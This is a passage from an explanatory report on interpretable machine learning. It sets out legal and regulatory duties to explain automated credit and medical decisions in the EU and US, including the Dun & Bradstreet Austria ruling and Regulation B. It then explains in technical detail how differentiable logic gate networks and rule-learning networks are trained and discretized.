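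The specification is often the main limit on verification. Engineers can describe a dangerous approach using distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write down the range of pixel values that covers every chest X-ray with pneumonia, so a proof that small pixel changes don't alter the diagnosis would not show whether the diagnosis is reliable at a new hospital. For the pneumonia tables, a verifier could in principle prove that changing asthma from "no" to "yes" never lowers the risk score, whatever the other features are. But someone would first have to suspect a problem with asthma, and in the pneumonia project that suspicion came from a readable rule. Networks built from logic gates are already logical formulas, so verification starts from a different point.

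### What do aviation and medical regulators ask for?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both performance evidence and explanation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. They must also provide evidence that the model performs reliably on new data and stays stable when its inputs change slightly. EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of such evidence.

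EASA separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people who use the system. A pilot may need to understand within seconds why a system recommends a diversion, while an accident investigator needs recorded data and much more detail. The agency also accepts that developers may be unable to explain a system's inner workings well enough. It then asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the system's outputs or providing a conventional backup. In November 2025, it began consulting on formal proposals that build on this work.

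The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on performance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, it asks manufacturers for test results on data kept separate from training, including results for relevant groups of patients, and for plans to monitor performance after release. It also asks them to describe the model, its data and its known limitations to users. A manufacturer can be this transparent about a device even if nobody can explain the individual predictions of its neural network.

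Explanation matters more in deciding whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a device, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however clear its explanations are. The developer of a tool that works from patient records may therefore have a choice between making the basis for its recommendations reviewable and submitting the tool to the FDA as a device.

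## What must be explained by law?

Aviation and medical regulators mostly want developers to explain a system to them or to the professionals who use it. Data protection and credit laws also entitle the person on the receiving end of a decision to an account of it. For a model that refuses loans, these are the main duties:

| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The company that controls the data | The person affected by an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
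| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organisation using it | Enough transparency to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado's AI law | The bank | The customer | The data behind a refusal and a way to correct it |

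### What did a €10 phone contract settle?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

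Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words covered an individual decision or only the general workings of the system. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, which rated her not creditworthy. Although the operator had refused her, the scoring company owed CK an explanation because of an earlier ruling. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it draws strongly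 on it.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weighting. It also sent her a score, which indicated that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this didn't explain how the company had arrived at its prediction. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least:

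- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the information.

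The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision under Article 22 if they don't understand what led to it.

Handing over the algorithm therefore isn't enough. The Court ruled out both a complex mathematical formula on its own and a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It added that the complexity of the processing doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. By this standard, a lender couldn't comply by sending an applicant the 62,000 weights of an ordinary neural network, or a list of five thousand rules, even if each rule was readable. A lender using the three-feature rule would only need to translate it into plain English.

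### Can a black box meet the European standard?

The Court said that for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can work out by running its model on altered applications, without having to interpret the model's inner workings.

The suggestion has limits, because the Court left the decision to the judges in Vienna and did not say which changes a company must report when a model has hundreds of features. The Court also required the explanation to make clear which personal data the company used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes this requirement slightly more broadly, as covering which data a company used and how it used them. A list of the inputs and a few well-chosen counterfactuals might be enough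 for a phone contract, but judges could reasonably want more when someone has lost a mortgage or a job.

The words "actually applied" exclude some post-hoc explanations. For example, Rudin describes a model that uses race to imitate a rearrest model, which would mislead a defendant about which data affected the original prediction. Dun & Bradstreet's own account had a similar defect if the score it sent CK was very good but the assessment it used was bad, because "equal weighting" would not then explain the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company would have to explain this discrepancy if the Austrian judges confirmed it.

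As with COMPAS, the main obstacle to understanding this scoring model was that the company wanted to keep it secret. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the model was too complicated. The expert expected to find a formula, factors and intervals, much like an ordinary scorecard.

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling the model a trade secret. It must give the supposedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that Austria couldn't apply a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This matters for black boxes because a company can build a model that misleads LIME or SHAP. An authority with access to the model itself can run it on real applications and check whether the explanation holds, even if nobody there can interpret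 the weights.

### What will the AI Act add?

The judgment concerns decisions that nobody meaningfully reviews. If a loan officer seriously considers a score before refusing someone a loan, Article 22 may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person is involved. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, recruiting staff and deciding who gets public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

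A bank using a black box can probably meet that duty. It could explain that the system put the applicant in the highest risk band, that the bank's policy is to refuse everyone in that band, and that an officer found no reason for an exception. The wording is less clear on whether the bank must also explain why the system put the applicant in that band. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal, the right to an explanation still comes mainly from the GDPR.

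Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The qualification suggests that legislators expected some systems to lack that ability. A company supplying a neural network could comply by explaining what a score of 0.8 means, which applicants the network's predictions are inaccurate for and when a person should override it. Article 11 also requires technical documentation for the authorities, including the system's general logic and main design choices.

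Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive has an earlier start date, 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also ask the lender to review the decision.

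In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed changes to the GDPR. One would make clear that a contract can justify a fully automated decision even if a person could have made it. Another would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Neither would remove the wording the court relied on in CK's case.

### What must a US lender tell a refused applicant?

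In the US, a lender that refuses consumer credit must send an adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to request the reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and it still applies after the removal of the effects test. The reasons must be specific, and Regulation B expressly rejects the explanations that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or to reach a qualifying score. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), lenders that use machine learning models must also explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately, both when they refuse credit and when they charge higher rates.

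The duty is modest in other ways. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against them. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't show whether the applicant's stay was too short. The notice also doesn't have to state what change would have led to approval.

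The commentary gives two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons from a credit score, and doesn't require a particular one. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

These methods can give different answers even for the simplest model. The neuron that reproduced the lending rule can serve as a scorecard if we reverse its signs. An applicant loses one point for a late payment, loses one for high debt and gains two for savings, and passes with a total of at least 0. Suppose that nine in ten of the people who score exactly 0 have a clean record, low debt and no savings, while the rest have a late payment, high debt and savings. Among all applicants, 20% have a late payment, 30% have high debt and 60% have savings. The refused applicant then compares as follows:

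| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Debt | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Savings are the least important factor by one method and the most important by the other. For a score that adds up points, these shortfalls are the score's Shapley values, with the comparison group as the reference. So US lenders were already choosing a reference group, with official approval, when they used scorecards anyone could read.

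The choice can determine what the applicant learns when there are a hundred factors, but it hardly matters when there are three, because the notice has room for all of them.

### Did the consumer bureau rule out black boxes?

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

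Under the 2022 circular, a lender may use any model if it can produce accurate reasons, although people sometimes cite the circular as a ban on black boxes. The bureau acknowledged that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, but cautioned that these approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that validation may be impossible with less interpretable models.

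The circulars explain how the bureau interprets existing law. If it withdrew them, lenders would lose the clearest official statement about algorithms, but the Act and Regulation B would still require them to give specific reasons.

In practice, the reasons for a refusal usually come from a second calculation. Law360's *3 ways to limit risks of black box AI in financial services* recommends developing a separate model that uses Shapley values to identify them. If the Shapley calculation is exact, the reasons are accurate in the sense that they correctly describe how the applicant differs from a reference group. Changing the top-ranked feature might still not help the applicant, and the notice rules don't require that it should. FinRegLab describes a more careful approach, in which lenders check how reliable an explanation technique is in the context where they plan to use it.

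An accurate notice can still hide unfairness. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that the rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies that lead to unfair decisions (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). In the home-ownership example, rent payments made the lender's decisions more equal. In other data they could make them less equal, and a notice citing "rental history" would look the same in both cases.

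An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the rental history, as PYMNTS points out. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows where to dispute a mistake.

### What will Colorado require?

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct inaccuracies.

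A bank can show someone the data without understanding the model, so it can easily meet this duty even with a black box. The list of data could be very long. A model with 500 features might have relied heavily on ten of them, and the data alone wouldn't identify those ten. But the list would help applicants find errors that a four-reason notice could miss. If an applicant finds another person's late payment on the list, and correcting the error would change the result, they have one of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough to contest a decision.

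### Do US bank supervisors require readable models?

Bank supervisors also want banks to understand their models, mainly because bad models lose money. From 2011 their standard reference was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

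The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies' guidance mentions interpretability once, as an option. To check whether a model's design is sound, a bank may examine the theory behind the model. The agencies suggest that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore assess a neural network by comparing it with a simpler model, without trying to explain the network's predictions. The guidance treats complexity as one of several sources of risk and calls for more rigorous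 testing when a complex model matters more to the bank.

The agencies' definition of a model excludes fixed rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a lending rule that a manager wrote down might not count as a model. The same rule would probably count if a logic network had learned it from past loans, because the lender would be relying on a statistical fit. Building a model from logic is therefore unlikely to exempt a bank from these checks.

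The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It still covers conventional neural networks for credit scoring. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in *American Banker*, complains that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

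On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the current US administration's name for AI in general. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions first among the activities the framework covers, and groups examiners' questions under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of many factors a bank may consider when classifying an AI use by risk, along with the consequences of a decision and whether it is reversible.

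This framework isn't binding either, although banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI framework for banks ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC does recognise that AI's opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation, and that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Applicants therefore keep the right to specific reasons. But the framework sets no standard for how good an explanation must be, so much depends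 on whether individual examiners decide to test the notices that give those reasons.

### Is the law asking for interpretable models?

US lenders must by law give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and European companies must be able to explain how they used someone's data. Carrow and colleagues are therefore partly right that legal compliance requires an understanding of which features drove a prediction. But these rules apply to the explanation the person receives, so a company can use any model as long as it can produce that explanation and the explanation is true.

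Some scholars doubt that it can. In 2022 Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and that the lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference group. Different methods often give conflicting explanations, so the lender can pick the one it prefers, and the applicant has no way to object. Such an explanation may formally satisfy a legal duty without giving the applicant real protection. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, from 2026, takes a similar view of contesting decisions.

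I find the argument about incentives convincing, but the problem is less specific to neural networks than it seems. The scorecard above is completely readable, yet a lender can still make savings the first reason or the last by choosing between two officially acceptable methods. Replacing a network with a scorecard would remove any doubt about how the points add up, but the lender would still choose the comparison. Regulators could narrow that choice by specifying the reference group, whatever model a lender uses.

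Another reply is that most of these duties call for fairly simple reasons, which a company can give without a complete theory of its model. An authority can test whether "You would have got the loan with savings" is true by running the deployed model. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying a person's data supports this reply. But it answers the charge that such explanations are arbitrary only if somebody checks them and the lender can't leave out the changes that would embarrass it.

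Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described a different difficulty in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model can be inscrutable, meaning nobody can follow its rules, or nonintuitive, meaning people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. An interpretable model helps with the first problem, but someone refused a loan because of the browser they used to apply may understand the rule and still want to know why the lender thinks it is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document the choices they made when building the model, which is closer to what Article 11 of the AI Act requires than to what an adverse action notice contains.

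A readable model still has a practical legal advantage, because a lender can check its explanations more easily. If the deployed model is the three-feature rule, a compliance officer can compare each notice with the rule directly. For a network with three hundred inputs, the officer has to choose which combinations to test and may later have to defend that choice to a regulator.

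## How does a network of learned logic gates work?

A gate network is one way to learn a rule like the lender's from past cases. Its units are logic gates with two inputs each, and training determines which type of gate each unit becomes. Gradient descent can't make that choice directly, because it works by small adjustments and a logic gate can't change gradually from AND to OR. Developers therefore train a smooth approximation of the network, then convert it into real gates.

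### Sixteen gates and random wiring

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design mainly to make predictions fast. Each unit takes two inputs from the previous layer. The software picks these connections at random before training and never changes them, so training only selects each unit's gate. Two binary inputs have four combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. The finished network has no weights, and four bits are enough to record each unit's gate.

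Petersen and colleagues assign a group of output gates to each class, count the 1s in each group and predict the class with the highest count. With one output gate per class, each class would score only 0 or 1, and ties would be common. Their smaller network for recognising handwritten digits is decomposable in Lipton's terms, since every gate has an exact meaning, but it has 48,000 gates, too many for anyone to simulate by hand.

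To train such a network, they let every value lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that an input is true. Each relaxed gate then outputs the probability that the real gate would output 1, on the assumption that its two inputs are independent. The sixteen gates form eight pairs of opposites:

| Gate | Relaxed form | Opposite gate | Relaxed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| always false | 0 | always true | 1 |
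| a AND b | ab | NAND (not both) | 1 − ab |
| a and not b | a − ab | b or not a | 1 − a + ab |
| b and not a | b − ab | a or not b | 1 − b + ab |
| a | a | not a | 1 − a |
| b | b | not b | 1 − b |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | XNOR (both or neither) | 1 − a − b + 2ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | NOR (neither) | 1 − a − b + ab |

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, every formula gives the same answer as the real gate.

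The lending rule needs two gates. Suppose that, partway through training, a network represents an applicant as L = 0.9, D = 0.2 and S = 0.3. Then:

L or D = 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.92

refusal score = 0.92 − 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.644

The relaxed score depends on how the network arranges a rule as well as on the rule's logic, so this score shouldn't be read as a 64% chance of refusal. The rule "(L and not S) or (D and not S)" has the same truth table, but its relaxed score is 0.682. The formula for OR assumes that its two inputs are independent, but both halves of this version depend on S.

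### How a unit settles on a gate

During training, each unit is a mixture of all sixteen gates. It has one adjustable weight w for each gate, and a function called softmax turns the weights into positive shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(wₖ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ)

output = Σₖ pₖ gₖ(a, b)

Here gₖ is the relaxed form of gate k. If a unit that receives L and D is currently 80% OR and 20% AND, its output for the applicant above is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.772.

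Slightly raising the weight on gate k changes the output at a rate of pₖ × (gₖ − output). This rate is about 0.118 for OR and −0.118 for AND. If this applicant did default, the score should have been higher, so gradient descent raises the weight on OR and lowers the weight on AND. Other cases may have the opposite effect. Petersen and colleagues observed that after many such steps, most units end up close to a single gate.

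### Learning the cutoffs and the wiring

A lender using this first design would have to decide in advance what counts as high debt, because the network accepts only true/false inputs. It would also depend on the random wiring happening to combine useful features. Yue and Jha made both the cutoffs and the wiring trainable. Their differentiable logic network has three kinds of layer.

The threshold layer turns numbers into true/false values. Each number goes to four or six units, and each unit computes

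t = σ(s(x − c))

where σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), c is the cutoff and s is the slope. With a cutoff of 40% and a slope of 20, a debt of 33% of income gives D = 0.2. Slopes start at only 2, which would give 0.47, so early in training the network hardly distinguishes this debt from one at the cutoff. The cutoffs start at the points where a small decision tree would split the feature, and both numbers then change with training. Features that are already categories skip this layer.

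In the gate layers, each unit has the gate weights described above and two further sets of weights, u and v, for choosing its inputs. During training each input is a mixture of the previous layer's outputs:

a = Σⱼ softmax(u)ⱼ xⱼ

b = Σⱼ softmax(v)ⱼ xⱼ

If a unit's first input is 70% L, 20% D and 10% S, then a = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.70. Middle layers also receive a new set of thresholded features, so a late gate can use debt directly without earlier gates having to pass it along.

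The sum layer gives each class a score by adding up the outputs of the last gate layer:

score for class m = Σⱼ σ(rⱼₘ) yⱼ

Here yⱼ is the output of gate j, and σ(rⱼₘ) is the strength of its link to class m. After training, a link counts fully if its strength is at least 0.8 and not at all otherwise. The score for class m is then the number of triggered rules linked to it, so rules for another class can outweigh a triggered rule.

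### Training in two phases

Yue and Jha alternate between learning what the units do and learning how to connect them:

```
repeat T times:
    keep only the top-weighted wires and the strong class links
    for E epochs:                              # phase I
        run the training cases through smooth thresholds
            and mixtures of gates
        adjust c, s and w by gradient descent

    make thresholds hard; keep only the top-weighted gate per unit
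    for E epochs:                              # phase II
        run the training cases through mixtures of wires
        adjust u, v and r by gradient descent

to predict:
    set each threshold unit to 1 if s(x - c) >= 0, otherwise 0
    apply each unit's one gate to its two inputs, layer by layer
    count the triggered rules linked to each class
    return the class with the highest count
```

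An epoch is one pass through the training cases. Even in phase II, when each unit has a single gate, the network uses that gate's relaxed formula, because the gate's inputs are mixtures and can take values such as 0.70.

Two further techniques make training easier. The first narrows the search. A unit that can use any of 16 gates and take each of its two inputs from any of 50 sources has 16 × 50 × 50 = 40,000 options. Yue and Jha found that eight gates and eight randomly chosen sources per input worked best, which leaves 512 options. They exclude the other gates and sources by setting their weights to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a share of 0. Petersen and colleagues had found that using all 16 gates always worked better than using a smaller set, but their units didn't learn which inputs to use.

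The eight gates are NOR, NAND, XOR, XNOR, OR, AND and the two that simply pass on an input. "A and not b" is missing, so the network can't build the lending rule in the obvious way. It can still build it from two NOR gates:

NOR(NOR(L, D), S)

For the applicant above, the inner gate gives 0.08 and the outer gate 0.644, exactly as before.

The second device is the straight-through estimator. After several layers of averaging, outputs drift towards the middle and cases start to look alike. The estimator sends the hard true/false value forward through the network but uses the smooth version to calculate gradients. If f is the hard value and g the smooth one, the unit outputs

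h = detach(f − g) + g

where "detach" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates gradients. The output h always equals f, but the software calculates its slope as if it were g. In the 80% OR example, the next layer would receive 1 instead of 0.772, while training would still be able to shift weight between OR and AND. The price is that gradient descent follows the slope of a function slightly different from the one the network computes.

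### Turning the network back into rules

After training, the developer discretizes the network. Every threshold becomes a hard cutoff, and every unit keeps only its top-weighted gate and inputs. The applicant's values of L = 0.9, D = 0.2 and S = 0.3 become 1, 0 and 0. The OR gate now outputs 1 instead of 0.92, and the refusal score is 1 instead of 0.644. If 0.5 is the dividing line, both scores lead to refusal.

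The relaxed and discretized networks don't always give the same answer. An applicant at L = 0.6, D = 0.2 and S = 0.4 has a relaxed score of 0.408, so the relaxed network's output is to lend. Discretization turns these inputs into the same 1, 0 and 0, and the real gates' output is to refuse. Applicants close to several cutoffs are most likely to get different answers from the two networks.

The developer then writes out the gates as formulas and simplifies them with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The two NOR gates become "(L or D) and not S". Simplification can also remove features. If training pushes a cutoff outside the range of the data, the threshold unit always gives the same answer, so an expression such as "L or false" reduces to "L". Yue and Jha found that the threshold layer selects features effectively in this way. One of their networks, which predicts liver disease,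 uses five of the ten available features.

For real decisions, the lender uses the discretized network rather than the relaxed one. The formulas are therefore the model itself, including its mistakes, so they can't differ from it the way a post-hoc explanation can.

### Why does the training signal fade?

To calculate how a weight in the first layer affects the error at the end, gradient descent multiplies slopes through every layer in between. In a gate network those slopes can be tiny. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this problem to the pairs of opposite gates.

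The outputs of each gate and its opposite add up to 1, so a unit that gives all sixteen gates an equal share outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are. Changing an input then has no effect, so no gradient passes back through the unit. Random starting weights make the shares slightly unequal, but most of the gates' slopes still cancel. Rüttgers and colleagues found that the gradient in a 40-layer network shrank to about 10⁻³⁴, roughly what dividing it by seven at every layer would produce.

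A remedy from 2024 is to start every unit as a near-copy of its first input. The weight on the gate "a" starts at 5 and the others at 0, which gives "a" a share of 91%. About 90% of the signal then survives each layer along that path, which leaves 1.6% after 40 layers, enough to train on. The disadvantage is that each unit starts out heavily weighted toward a gate that only copies its input.

Rüttgers and colleagues also removed the opposing gates from the calculation. A two-input gate is fully described by its outputs for the four possible input combinations, so four numbers between 0 and 1 can replace the sixteen weights:

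output = (1−a)(1−b)q₀₀ + (1−a)b q₀₁ + a(1−b)q₁₀ + ab q₁₁

For an OR gate, q₀₀ is 0 and the other three are 1. After training, each q rounds to 0 or 1. On an image task, a deep network of this kind needed about 26,000 training steps to match the best accuracy that the sixteen-weight version reached after 222,000. With ordinary random starting values, the gradient still faded under the new formula, falling to about 10⁻¹⁶ after 40 layers, so the researchers combined the formula with the near-copy start.

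A strong signal doesn't guarantee that extra layers will help. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept training stable in randomly wired networks, but accuracy on an image benchmark still fell from 50.6% with 4 layers to 47.9% with 150. Random wiring soon connects an early gate to almost every output, so the gate receives conflicting training signals. When An and colleagues gave each output its own chain of gates, with one fresh input feature at every step, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.5% over the same range. In a 100-layer network of this type, 88% of the gates just passed along the value they received, so the number of layers or gates can greatly overstate how much logic a reader would have to follow.

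Suh and Jha train the logic network to match both the yes/no labels and an ordinary neural network's graded predictions.

### What does discretization cost?

The loss of accuracy ranges from negligible to serious. Petersen and colleagues lost less than 0.1% on handwritten digits. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that, on harder images, discretization can reduce accuracy by about 3% and almost half of the network remained unused. The loss was larger in deeper networks. Yue and Jha describe the loss on tables of features as typically small, and discretization sometimes reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn accidents of the training data.

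Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, divides this gap into two parts. The first comes from replacing relaxed arithmetic with true/false operations, as with the applicant whose score of 0.408 became 1, and disappears if all the inputs are already 0 or 1. The second comes from replacing a mixture of gates with a single gate.

The gate with the highest weight can represent a mixture poorly. In an example from Rüttgers and colleagues, a unit is 40% "a", 30% "b" and 30% OR. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. Discretization chooses "a", so the unit wrongly outputs 0 for (0,1). If a were late payment and b high debt, the finished rule would ignore debt even though the trained mixture responded strongly to it. If each gate is instead stored as four numbers, one for each input pair, discretization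 rounds each output separately and the unit becomes OR.

To reduce the gap, Yousefi and colleagues add random noise to the gate weights during training, use the gate with the highest resulting weight, and calculate gradients with the straight-through estimator. The network therefore trains with single gates and learns not to depend on a precise mixture. This reduced the gap by 98%, left no gates unused and made training up to 4.5 times faster. The benefit may not extend to tabular data, where Yue and Jha tried similar noise and saw no improvement.

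Another approach is to sharpen the choices gradually. Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, adapted their network to predict amounts, such as insurance costs, by giving each rule in the final sum its own coefficient. They divide every weight inside a softmax or sigmoid by a temperature that starts high and falls during training. If a unit has two candidate gates with weights 2 and 1, their shares are 55% and 45% at a temperature of 5, and 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first gate's share is more than 99.99%. Without this schedule, average R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model accounts for, fell from 0.802 to 0.785.

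The regression version also learns gates, wires and cutoffs in a single stage. Its average R² was 0.802, compared with 0.799 for training in two alternating phases, a difference too small to show that one stage is generally better. For classification, the two-phase method had worked better. Yue and Jha (2025) describe a later version for data recorded over time in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification*, where an automatic search chooses between the two methods for each dataset.

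A network can lose accuracy when it is discretized, even if every unit puts almost all its weight on one gate. Gerlach proved that such a network can be the best possible relaxed network and still, once discretized, be worse than another choice of gates by a fixed amount. For example, suppose a network adds up 1,000 units that are each 99% "always false" and 1% "always true". The relaxed total is 10. Choosing the top gate for every unit gives 0, although making ten of the units "always true" would have kept the total at 10. Developers therefore need to measure the accuracy of the discretized network itself.

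### How much work does a prediction take?

Training is slow because every unit has to evaluate many gates and possible connections at once, but prediction needs very little computation. Yue and Jha count AND and OR as one basic operation each and NOT as free. By that method, the lending rule takes two operations, and adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 140. An ordinary neural network does many additions and multiplications.

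On the COMPAS data, Yue and Jha counted about 2,700 basic operations per prediction for their logic network and 647,000 for an ordinary neural network. A decision tree needed only 229, and trees used fewer operations than logic networks on 19 of the 20 datasets. The logic network's advantage over neural networks is smaller on a normal processor, which has dedicated circuits for arithmetic. In the regression tests, the logic network used 86 times fewer basic operations than the neural network but was only about three times faster at single predictions, taking 12.6 microseconds against 39.8. When the processor handled 32 cases together, the logic network took 1.11 microseconds per case and the neural network took 1.62.

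## How does a network that learns IF-THEN rules work?

A rule network learns each rule as a single unit, whereas in a gate network a reader may have to piece a rule together from many two-input gates. The lending rule becomes two rules: IF late payment AND no savings, THEN refuse; and IF high debt AND no savings, THEN refuse. Together they form an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Every Boolean formula can be written this way. The Neural Logic Network of Perreault and colleagues has this form built in, with a layer of AND units for the rules and an OR unit for each class.

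### What a weight means

In a Neural Logic Network, each weight lies between −1 and 1. Its size is a probability, and its sign shows whether that probability applies to the input or to its absence. In an AND unit, a weight of 0.8 on late payment means an 80% probability that the rule requires a late payment, and a weight of −0.8 on savings means an 80% probability that it requires the absence of savings. In an OR unit, the weight gives the probability that the input, or its absence, is sufficient.

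Each unit also has a bias that accounts for relevant facts missing from the data. For an AND unit, the bias a is the probability that any unrecorded conditions hold when the recorded ones do. For an OR unit, the bias o is the probability that the class is present even when no rule applies.

AND = a × Πⱼ (1 − wⱼ⁺(1 − xⱼ)) (1 − wⱼ⁻xⱼ)

OR = 1 − (1 − o) × Πⱼ (1 − wⱼ⁺xⱼ) (1 − wⱼ⁻(1 − xⱼ))

Here xⱼ is the probability that input j is true. If the weight is positive, w⁺ is its value and w⁻ is 0. If the weight is negative, w⁻ is its absolute value and w⁺ is 0. Each factor in the AND formula is the probability that its input doesn't block the rule.

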